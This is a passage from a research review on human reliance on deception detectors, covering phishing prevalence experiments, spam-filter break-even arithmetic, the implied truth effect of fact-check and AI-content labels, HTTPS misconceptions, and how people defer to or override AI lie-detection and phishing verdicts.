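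Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people sorted emails into legitimate and not legitimate. *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy* gives the details of the design. In the first experiment, 75 people had an hour to sort 100, 200 or 300 emails, and a heavy load made the task seem harder. In the second, 54 people each judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing, and people were less sensitive to phishing emails when they were rare. The third, with 72 people, varied both the load and the share of phishing emails, and a heavy load lowered accuracy when half of the emails were phishing.

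In both studies, people did worse when phishing was rare. But Sarno and Neider found a loss of discernment, while the visual search research finds almost none. The difference may be noise, since each phishing email moves a person's hit rate by 20 points when they see only five. It could also reflect a real difference between the tasks. A person who stops looking early gathers less evidence, and in email the best evidence often takes an extra step to reach, such as checking the sender's full address or where a link leads. Skipping that step could reduce discernment more than looking at an X-ray image for less time.

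Phishing detection was also poor throughout Sarno and Neider's experiments, staying near chance, although participants were confident and found the task easy. People did much better on the emails in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), labeling 25.3% of synthetic phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of legitimate ones as phishing. That is a d′ of about 1.9, twice that of the lie-detection classifier described earlier. The accuracy figures suggest that nearly half of the emails were phishing, so the same people might miss more than a quarter of phishing emails in a real inbox, where phishing is rarer.

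One attempt to repeat the email finding failed. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, used real emails, and more of them than the earlier study, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Miss rates, thresholds and discernment did not differ significantly between the groups. The study may have been too small to find the effect, but its null result counts against treating the effect as established for phishing.

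A related experiment suggests that the pace of work matters. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people watch a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. Matches appeared in either 5% or 20% of updates, and nobody got feedback during the task. People caught 72% of the matches at the lower rate and 83% at the higher one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Nearly all of it came from the people working at the faster pace:

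| Pace | Caught when 5% of updates held a match | Caught when 20% did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates a minute | 56% | 77% |

With only six people in each cell, this pattern is suggestive at most. But it is plausible that rarity hurts detection more when people are in a hurry. If so, the prevalence effect would be a smaller problem for a person who reads ten emails a day than for a clerk who processes hundreds.

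### When a filter helps even though people get worse

The number of deceptions that succeed depends on how many reach people as well as on the share people miss. Suppose 1,000,000 messages include 10,000 deceptive ones. Without a filter, people miss 20% of these, so 2,000 succeed. With a filter that stops 99% of them, only 100 get through, but people have grown careless and miss 60%, so 60 succeed. Successful deceptions fall by 97%, even though people have become three times as likely to miss a deceptive message that reaches them.

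To find out when a filter backfires, let D be the number of deceptive messages, m₀ the miss rate without the filter, m₁ the miss rate with it, and h the filter's hit rate. Without the filter, D × m₀ deceptions succeed. With it, D × (1 − h) messages get through and people miss a share m₁ of those. The filter therefore helps if

D × (1 − h) × m₁ < D × m₀

and dividing both sides by D × (1 − h) gives

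m₁ < m₀ / (1 − h)

The table applies this to filters of different strengths, with the original miss rate kept at 20%.

| Filter's hit rate | Deceptive messages that get through | Miss rate at which the filter starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | above 40% |
| 70% | 3,000 | above 67% |
| 80% | 2,000 | none |
| 99% | 100 | none |

Even if people believed every message that got past the 99% filter, only 100 deceptions would succeed, compared with 2,000 with no filter. In general, a filter can't increase the number of successful deceptions if it catches at least as large a share as people caught by themselves, which is 80% here. The 50% filter lets through 5,000 deceptive messages, so if people come to miss half of them, 2,500 succeed, 500 more than with no filter.

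The experiments suggest that the prevalence effect alone would not push people past the limit. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's study, the miss rate rose about fourfold, but the number of targets missed per 1,000 displays fell from about 35 to 3. In the address-monitoring experiment, matches became four times rarer and the miss rate rose from 17% to 28%, so the total number missed fell by more than half. A 50% filter makes deceptive messages only twice as rare, so the miss rate would have to double for the filter to backfire. That would probably require a cause other than rarity, such as a belief that the filter has already checked everything.

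The same reasoning limits what attackers can gain by holding back. An attacker who cuts the attack rate from 20% to 1% sends a twentieth as many attacks, so each would have to be 20 times as likely to succeed to get the same number of successes. That is impossible if more than 5% of attacks already succeeded. Holding back makes more sense for an attacker who needs only one success and could be exposed by a single reported email.

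### How careless is it sensible to be?

Some of the decline in vigilance may be a reasonable response to a safer inbox. Signal detection theory gives a rule for the best threshold. A person should treat a message as deceptive only if the evidence for deception, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(honest messages ÷ deceptive messages) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose that being fooled is 100 times as harmful as wrongly doubting an honest message. Before the 99% filter, there are 99 honest messages for each deceptive one, so the required ratio is about 1. If the filter removes no honest messages, there are 9,900 for each deceptive one afterward, and the required ratio is 99.

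With the d′ of 1.9 calculated above, a person using the best threshold would catch about 83% of deceptive messages before the filter is introduced, and about 7% of those that still get through afterwards. This would look like a collapse in vigilance, but successful deceptions would fall from about 1,700 to 93, and honest messages wrongly doubted from about 173,000 to 350. Nobody calculates like this while reading email, and people may set their threshold too high or too low. But as long as the filter keeps working, a high miss rate among well-protected people does not in itself show that anything has gone wrong with them.

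The break-even rule counts every deception equally, but the ones that get past a filter may be the most harmful. Kaspersky gives the example of an attacker who takes over a business partner's mailbox and writes from there. Even an excellent filter can leave an organization worse off if it makes people careless about such rare, costly attacks. Suppose each of the 9,900 messages the filter stops would have cost $200 if it had fooled someone, and people's miss rate for the 100 that get through rises from 20% to 60%. The filter prevents 1,980 losses (20% of 9,900), worth $396,000, but 40 more of the 100 succeed. It does net harm if each of those 40 costs more than $9,900, which a fraudulent invoice could easily exceed.

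### What field evidence would have to show

No direct field evidence shows that people with better spam filters are worse at detecting the deception that remains, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this. The experiments vary how rare attacks are over a single session, whereas a filter may affect what people expect and have a chance to learn over years.

A filter changes which phishing emails reach people's inboxes, so comparing how often people fall for those emails would not show whether they have become less vigilant. Suppose that people would catch 8,000 easy messages out of the 10,000 deceptive ones and miss 2,000 hard ones. A filter that stops 5,000 of the easy ones leaves 3,000 easy and 2,000 hard, which raises the miss rate from 20% to 40% although nobody has become less vigilant. With the 99% filter, all 100 remaining messages could be hard ones, so even a miss rate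 of 100% would not be evidence of erosion.

A fair test would involve sending the same planted phishing emails to people with stronger and weaker filters, preferably with the filters assigned at random. The emails would have to be equally hard for both groups to spot. Steves and colleagues rate difficulty by how many telltale signs an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work, since a fake invoice is much more convincing to someone who pays invoices. An employer that already runs phishing simulations could run this test at little extra cost by upgrading its filter one department at a time.

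## Do people read the absence of a flag as a sign of safety?

People who believe that a filter has checked everything have little reason to check again, so they may treat an item as safe because the detector did not flag it. This reliance on silence can be reasonable, because a missing flag is evidence of honesty whenever the detector flags deceptive items more often than honest ones. Experiments with news headlines suggest that people do make this inference, though only weakly on average. People also seem to make it when the labels have nothing to do with whether a claim is true.

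### What a missing flag is worth

Suppose that 10 of 100 messages are deceptive, and a detector flags half of those and no honest ones. Five deceptive messages remain among the 95 without a flag, so an unflagged message still has a 5.3% chance of being deceptive. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate:

chance that an unflagged item is deceptive = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

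With the base rate still at 10% and no false alarms, the result depends on how much the detector catches:

| Hit rate | Chance that an unflagged item is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A user of the 50% detector is right to relax a little when a message isn't flagged, since the missing flag nearly halves the chance that the message is deceptive. But if she thinks the detector catches 99% of deceptive messages, she will estimate that chance at about 1 in 900 when it is 1 in 19. The same arithmetic applies to someone who oversees an AI system and receives no alert about it.

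A hit rate is easy to overestimate because it depends on coverage (the share of items the detector examines) as well as accuracy. Fact-checkers may be right about nearly every claim they examine but examine very few. Checking and labeling also take time. According to a leaked Facebook email from 2017, the company took more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. During those days, readers could not infer anything about the article's accuracy from the missing label.

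### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether warnings on some false headlines make people more inclined to believe the rest. They started with a Bayesian model of a reader who doesn't know whether fact-checkers have examined a given headline. In a simplified version, a share p of headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine each headline with probability c and never make mistakes. If they label only the false ones, a headline without a label is either true, or false and unexamined. The chance that it is true is

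p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

which is higher than p whenever fact-checkers examine anything at all. If they also label the true headlines they examine, a missing label means only that nobody has looked, and the chance goes back to p. The model therefore predicts that "verified" labels will remove the effect.

In the first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the line "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the 12 false headlines. The warning lowered ratings of those six headlines by about 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The group that saw warnings also rated the headlines without one about 1.1 points higher than the first group did, and the increase was about the same for false headlines as for true ones.

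The second study used a much more visible label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 social media users which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

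| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labeled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabeled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, labeled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabeled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When "FALSE" was the only label used, people became more willing to share unlabeled false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues put this implied truth effect at roughly a third of the warning effect in both studies. For false headlines in the second study, it was closer to half (6.4 versus 13.7 percentage points).

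Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, as the model predicted, and even reversed it slightly. But it also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. The labels may also work less well outside the experiment. Real fact-checkers concentrate on suspicious claims, so even with both labels in use, an unlabeled headline would be somewhat more likely than average to be true. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* points out that few studies have followed the effect of fact-checks on true statements over several weeks.

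### Did people rely on missing labels too much?

The experiments show that missing labels influence people, but on average people seem to have responded to them less than they could have. In the first study, 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true, so a missing warning should have raised a well-informed reader's confidence that a headline was true from 50% to 67%. In the second, 16 of the 20 unlabeled headlines were true, which would justify 80% confidence. Yet accuracy ratings rose by only about one point, and willingness to share by four to six. The comparison is rough, because participants didn't know how many headlines were false and people don't share everything they believe.

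The averages may hide a minority who relied far too much on the labels. In the second study, 38% of the group that saw only "FALSE" labels thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabeled headlines, although the instructions had explained that unchecked headlines would also have no label. In the group that also saw "TRUE" labels, only 16% thought so.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than about a third of false headlines get a warning, such mistakes will outweigh the warnings' benefit and overall belief in false news will increase. This assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size when warnings are scarce, although they acknowledge that it may shrink if people realize that most headlines go unchecked.

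Labels can't leave a Bayesian reader worse off on average if she knows what share of false headlines get them. Suppose half of all headlines are false and 10% of the false ones get a label. This reader gives an unlabeled headline a 52.6% chance of being true and a labeled one no chance, so her average confidence in false headlines falls from 50% to 47%. If she wrongly believed that 75% of false headlines get a label, she would give unlabeled ones an 80% chance, and her average confidence in false headlines would rise to 72%.

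If half of headlines are false, the labels do net harm once readers overestimate coverage (the share of false headlines that get labeled) by more than a factor of two. If only a tenth are false, readers would have to overestimate it tenfold. An overestimate that large is plausible only when coverage is very low, as it may be for fact-checks on social media. It is impossible for a spam filter that catches most spam, because coverage can't exceed 100%.

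### Other tests of the effect

The direct effect of warnings is well established, but there is much less evidence for the implied truth effect. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, tested 2,994 people and found that labeling some false headlines had no significant effect on belief in unlabeled ones. Participants saw six false headlines, and in the groups shown labels, four of the six had one. Belief in the other two was 0.02 points higher on a four-point scale when the labels read "Disputed", and 0.04 points higher when they read "Rated false". Pennycook and colleagues' first study found an increase of about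 0.03 on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small. Their result is therefore compatible with both an implied truth effect and none.

They also tried a general warning about misleading articles, a possible way to stop people from trusting whatever has no label. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12, so people became more skeptical without getting any better at telling true from false.

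Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, looked for a similar effect from comments in which social media users correct a false post. Among 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, correcting some false posts did not significantly change belief in the uncorrected ones. But the comments barely changed belief even in the posts they corrected, so any effect on the others would have been tiny. People also don't expect strangers to correct every false post, so the lack of a correction doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the post.

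The implied truth effect is probably real, since it appeared in two large studies and disappeared when the model predicted it would. But the effect is small, and both studies come from the same research group. Both also measure what people say about headlines in a survey, so they don't show how people respond to missing labels after months of using a platform.

### Labels for AI-generated content

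Several governments now require labels on AI-generated content, partly to protect people from misinformation. These labels indicate how content was made, but a real photograph can illustrate a lie just as well as a generated image. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested whether people distinguish between how content was made and whether it is true.

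In April 2025, researchers showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether they believed each post's claim. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. The control group saw no labels. The second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every generated image. The third group saw the same label, but one in three images was mislabeled. The main analysis compares the control group with the other two combined.

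The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images, raising the share rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images. The published statistical model implies that their odds of rejecting one were about 14% lower, a drop of roughly three percentage points from a starting level of about 72%. The same model implies that they also believed fewer true claims with AI-generated images, by about five percentage points. Overall, discernment fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41.

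These people had less reason to rely on missing labels than Pennycook and colleagues' participants. In the headline experiments, unlabeled headlines were less likely to be false than labeled ones. In this study, exactly half of the claims were false whether or not the image was AI-generated, so the labels carried no information about truth. Participants may have come in with the reasonable belief that AI-generated images often accompany false claims, but that belief misled them in this set of posts.

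The implied truth effect is only one possible explanation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may also draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. The three-point drop includes some human-made images that were wrongly labeled, so the effect on unlabeled ones may be slightly larger. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines and found no such spillover. For now, the finding rests on a single study of images.

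Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a stronger sample but asked a different question. They surveyed 3,861 British adults selected at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, each person read one article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation in general.

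Each person in the British study saw only one article, so the study can't show whether labeling some items makes the unlabeled ones more believable. It does suggest that a single AI label won't make people warier of online news in general. If both results hold up, labels could make unlabeled falsehoods more convincing without making people more cautious overall.

Even the direct effect of AI labels is uncertain. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which the labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. In the image study, however, the labels lowered belief in both true and false content.

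Platforms also miss much of the content they are supposed to label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labeled only 61% of the test uploads that carried standard technical markers of AI generation, and 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in the sample. If a tenth of images were AI-generated and platforms labeled a third of those, an unlabeled image would still have about a 7% chance of being AI-generated. Even if platforms labeled every AI-generated image, a missing label would not show that the claim beside an image was true.

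### When people take encryption for honesty

People can make a similar mistake with HTTPS, since phishing sites can use it too. In *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues tested whether HTTPS makes phishing more convincing. In March 2018, they sent 266 staff of a university IT organization an email claiming that an attacker might have compromised their device. A randomly chosen half got an HTTPS link to a copy of the university's login page, and the rest got an HTTP link.

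Among people known to have opened the email, 72.0% of those with an HTTPS link clicked it, compared with 60.0% of those with an HTTP link, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The researchers could detect that someone had opened the email only if the email program loaded an image, which happened for 52.0% of the HTTPS group and 61.5% of the HTTP group. When everyone kept in the analysis is counted, the click rates are nearly equal, at 37.6% for HTTPS and 36.9% for HTTP. Of everyone kept in the analysis, 25.6% of the HTTPS group and 20.5% of the HTTP group entered a password, a difference that could also be due to chance.

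The experiment is therefore weak evidence that HTTPS makes phishing more effective. Interviews offer better evidence that some people misunderstand HTTPS. In an earlier study that Ma and colleagues cite, three of 18 ordinary users believed that HTTPS protected them from phishing. Ten people who fell for the fake login page answered a follow-up survey. One described HTTPS content as "secure and protected", and another had clicked the link because they trusted the email filter.

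Chrome has since removed the misleading word "Secure" from the address bar for HTTPS sites. But a phishing site with HTTPS now looks normal unless a detector flags it, and users still have to know that a missing warning doesn't mean the site is honest.

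## How do people use an AI's verdict that someone is lying?

People who see no flag have to guess what the detector concluded. With an explicit verdict, they know, but they can still make two opposite mistakes. They can follow the verdict instead of checking the evidence themselves (automation bias), or reject it even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). In experiments on lie detection, most people have erred toward aversion, but those who asked for a verdict usually followed it.

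How much people should defer to a classifier depends on whether it detects lies more accurately than they do. It usually does when judging a stranger's statement, so people would do best to copy its verdict. People have some knowledge of their own about emails and headlines, so copying blindly can make their judgments less accurate.

### More accusations with a classifier

The weekend-plans experiment by von Schenk and colleagues divided judges into four equal groups. One group judged unaided, one saw the classifier's verdict automatically, and one could buy it. The fourth could try to buy the verdict but got a refund instead, which let the researchers check whether people who want a verdict are more suspicious to begin with. The classifier used Google's language model BERT. Judges earned 50 pence for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were false and that an accusation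 put the writer's bonus at risk.

The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracy and accusation rates.

| Group | Accuracy | Statements called lies | Lies caught | Truths called lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46.47% | 19.22% | 16% | 23% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 56.47% | 30.39% | 37% | 24% |
| Verdict for sale | 50.78% | 31.76% | 33% | 31% |
| Verdict for sale but withheld | 48.43% | 23.14% | 22% | 25% |
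| Classifier alone | 66.86% | 63.92% | 81% | 47% |

Without AI, people called fewer than one in five statements lies. When everyone saw the AI's verdict, accusations rose by 11 percentage points, and nearly all of the additional ones were correct. When people could buy the verdict, accusations rose by about as much, but many of the additional ones were against honest writers, and accuracy stayed at chance.

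Only 31% of judges in that group bought the verdict. When it was "lie", 84.91% of the buyers accused the writer, compared with 40.18% of the people who saw the same verdict without asking. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that everyone half trusted the classifier. Suppose that 31% of people respond as the buyers did, while the other 69% ignore the verdict and accuse 20% of the time, as non-buyers did. The accusation rate after a "lie" verdict would then be

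0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%

which is what happened. Von Schenk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the overall accusation rates. Each judge saw only one statement, so the experiment can't confirm it directly, but automation bias and algorithm aversion may describe different people more than a general human tendency.

### Does the AI take the blame?

Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the increase in accusations to reduced accountability. A false accusation harms the accused and can harm the accuser too. Since people can't reliably spot lies, it is safest for them to accuse nobody. A classifier makes accusing safer because the accuser can shift responsibility to the machine.

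The withheld verdicts suggest that buyers made accusations mostly because of the verdict itself, not because they were more suspicious to begin with. People who tried to buy a verdict but didn't get one made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't try. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it is far too small to explain an accusation rate of 85%.

The evidence that judges bought the verdict so they could blame the AI is weaker. Those who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no more likely to buy it. Judges were more likely to buy it if they thought the classifier was better at detecting lies than the average person or than themselves, which suggests they wanted the right answer. A better test of the accountability argument would vary whether the accused learns that an AI was involved.

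Whatever the motive, skepticism rose with delegation here. But the direction depends on how often the detector flags statements as lies, and this classifier flagged 64% of them. When it judged a statement true, people made fewer accusations than they would have unaided. They accused 13.04% of the time if they saw the verdict automatically and 5.56% if they had bought it. About 10 in 36 of the statements it judged true were lies, so the buyers trusted these statements too much.

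If q is the share of statements a classifier flags, and people respond to each verdict as those who saw it automatically did, total accusations fall below the unaided level when

40.18% × q + 13.04% × (1 − q) < 19.22%

or when q is below about 23%. Browser warnings are much rarer than that. People who responded to them in the same way would end up less skeptical overall, even though they became more skeptical of the few sites with a warning.

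### Overruling the classifier

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, gave people more room to disagree. Their classifier counted words from different categories in statements about plans for the coming week. The 586 judges rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For one group, the slider started in the middle. For the other two, it started at the classifier's score, which the instructions attributed to an AI program. One of those two groups could move the slider freely, while the other could move it by at most 10 points.

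| Judge | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to override | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could override the classifier freely did no better than people who had never seen its score. Both groups agreed with the classifier on about 47% of statements, so its score seems to have had almost no influence. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to truth bias, the tendency to believe others, because people mostly moved the slider toward "truthful". The 10-point limit helped only because it stopped people from overriding the classifier freely.

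Even on the 180 borderline statements, which the classifier scored between 40 and 60, people who were free to override it were right less often (55%) than the classifier alone (62%). The instructions did not tell people how accurate the classifier was, so they had little reason to trust it over their own judgment.

Loconte and colleagues told their 373 participants how accurate the AI was (54% or 89%). Participants judged statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, alongside the AI's verdicts. The AI was fictitious, but its verdicts were right about as often as stated. Each verdict came with a confidence level, from indecisive to very confident.

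People departed further from confident verdicts, especially accusations, although the researchers had expected them to stay closer to confident verdicts from the better model. Part of this effect comes from how departure is measured. On a scale from 0 (deceptive) to 100 (truthful), someone who ignores the AI and always answers 50 departs by 45 points from a confident accusation of 5 but by only 5 points from a low-confidence one of 45. The measure can't explain the whole effect, because it would apply equally to "truthful" verdicts, and people's departures from those did not grow significantly with the AI's confidence.

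On average, people also gave the AI some weight. Its accusations averaged about 25 on the scale and its "truthful" verdicts about 75, a gap of 50 points. People's own answers to the two kinds of verdict were about 30 points apart with the 89% model and 20 points apart with the 54% model, or roughly 60% and 40% of the AI's gap. By that measure, they relied too little on a very good detector and too much on a nearly useless one.

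This made them less accurate than the better model. The chance that a randomly chosen truth got a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie was 90% for the model alone and 76% for people who had seen its verdicts. With the weaker model, the figures were 54% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overconfidence, since people who thought they could do better than the model departed from it further. The other is the social consequences of calling someone a liar. The second is harder to support with this experiment, because participants heard of no consequences for the accused and earned nothing extra for being right.

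### Advice about emails

People might follow an AI's advice more readily when it calls an email fake, because that doesn't accuse anyone they know of lying. In *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) tested online how a phishing detector's mistakes affect its users. In the experiment, 510 people sorted 20 emails with an aid that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its mistakes were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. Some people read the aid's exact reliability, and some learned from immediate feedback.

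People agreed less with an aid that raised false alarms than with one that missed phishing. The 60% reliable aid that made only misses passed eight phishing emails out of 20 as legitimate, yet people still agreed with it more than they should have. Feedback reduced this overreliance and raised accuracy, but telling people how reliable the aid was did not raise accuracy by itself. The researchers concluded that an unreliable aid should err toward false alarms. That makes sense for someone who checks each email, but over months, repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore the aid's warnings, known as the cry-wolf effect.

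Steelman, Schuetz and Syler found that 97% of users relied only partially on anti-phishing programs that the researchers described as 100% accurate, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas's Walton College. Frequent correct warnings increased trust, while false ones reduced it. Users also distrusted tools when they didn't understand how the tools worked. Some of this reluctance is sensible, since real filters make mistakes and users can't easily verify a claim of perfect accuracy.

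Explaining the verdict might help. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which explanations written by language models worked as well in phishing warnings as those written by people. Explanations that pointed out an email's suspicious features had some benefits when the email really was phishing. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the verdict to change, were better at reassuring people about false alarms. A detector can't choose between the two styles on this basis because it doesn't know which of its warnings are false.

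More specific advice can also do more harm when it is wrong. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) gave 489 people either generic tips, accurate advice about the particular email, or similar advice with occasional errors. Email-specific advice helped more than generic tips, but the errors misled some people and reduced their accuracy.

In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), 140 people judged four emails and could consult a chatbot running GPT-3.5, while 155 others judged the same emails alone. In an earlier test, the model had labeled a genuine message from Amazon as spam and a fake job offer as legitimate, but had classified the other two emails correctly. People were right 70.8% of the time with the chatbot and 72.5% without it, although 84.6% of chatbot users' ratings expressed agreement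 with its answers.

That looks like automation bias, but people can say they agree with a chatbot without deferring to it. For the fake job offer, 88.6% of chatbot users said they agreed with the chatbot, yet 96.8% correctly labeled the email spam. Perhaps the chatbot gave better answers in conversation than in the earlier test, or people said they agreed but didn't act on its answer. The Amazon email result is more worrying, because only 19.4% of chatbot users recognized the email as genuine, compared with 28.2% of those working alone, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

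The chatbot had a clearer effect on what people noticed, or at least reported noticing. When explaining their judgment of a fake Netflix email, 90% of people working alone mentioned the sender's address and 76% mentioned the link, compared with 45% and 32% of chatbot users. Both groups caught this email about 96% of the time, so skipping those checks didn't reduce accuracy here. It could if only the sender's address showed that an email was fake.

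### Wrong and uncertain fact-checks

Many people have opinions about political headlines before an AI checks them. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw no fact-checks, a second saw fact-checks written by people, a third saw ChatGPT's, and a fourth could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

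The model was GPT-3.5, and its answers were lopsided:

| Headlines | Called true | Called false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Seeing the AI's answers did not make people significantly better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points, mainly because people believed more of the true ones.

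ChatGPT's mistakes affected what people believed. When it called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, although that result comes from only two headlines. Its correct verdicts on 18 false headlines did not significantly reduce belief.

When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, participants found the headline more believable. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, but participants couldn't have known this because nobody told them which headlines were true. They may have reasoned that ChatGPT would have called the headline false if it were, which is the same inference people make when a headline has no label.

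People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks looked at a little over half of them. They were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when they had looked at ChatGPT's correct verdict that it was false than when they had not. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't show cause and effect, because people may have clicked mostly on headlines they already found plausible and then kept their opinion. In the weekend-plans experiment, by contrast, people who asked for a verdict usually followed it.

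### When people defer and when they override

Feedback has the clearest effect on whether people defer to the right advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. People discussed five questions with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation then accepted a reliable adviser's answer 67% of the time and an unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, people did not learn which adviser to trust, and accepted the reliable one's answer 38% of the time and the unreliable one's 48%.

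Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out whether someone lied, so their trust in a lie detector will depend heavily on other things, such as its reputation and how it presents its verdicts.

People who are more confident in their own answer are more likely to override an AI's. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were surer of their initial answer were harder to persuade. Similarly, people who thought they could outperform the lie detector deviated more from its verdicts. Confidence is a poor guide in lie detection, because people can feel confident while performing at chance.

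How people respond also depends on whether the verdict is "true" or "lie". In the weekend-plans study, people who saw the verdict without asking for it followed 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. Users of phishing aids likewise tolerated misses more readily than false alarms. Both findings suggest that people defer more easily to advice that lets them carry on as normal. The first could also occur if most people ignored the classifier, because they would have called most statements true anyway. Under either explanation, people scrutinize a lie the AI missed less than a true statement it wrongly flagged.

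In lie detection, asking for a verdict was the strongest predictor of deferring to it, but the headline study shows that asking doesn't guarantee deference in other tasks. Telling people how accurate a detector is brings their reliance on it closer to what its accuracy justifies, but not close enough. People who were told that a detector was 54% accurate still gave its verdicts considerable weight.

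### What newer models change

Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now outdated. BERT dates from 2018, Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier counted words, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The experiments are still useful evidence of how people respond to a detector of a given accuracy, but not of how accurate today's detectors are.

Newer models do not seem much better than older ones at judging lies from text alone. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 classification models and estimated their accuracy at 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. Language models trained for the task did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. Testing a model on a different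 dataset lowered accuracy by about five points. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the estimate is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) also found weak performance, with large language models right 54.6% of the time, about as often as unaided people. The models judged between 32% and 88% of statements truthful, depending on which theory of deception the researchers gave them. An instruction that users never see could therefore determine whether a detector accuses most people or few and, as the weekend-plans experiment suggests, whether its users become more or less skeptical.

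In these experiments, the AI judged statements only by their words. Current AI agents can also search for records that confirm or contradict a claim, which may catch lies much better. The lie-detection experiments did not test how people respond to a verdict that comes with evidence. People would have better reasons to accept such a verdict, and they could check the evidence themselves.

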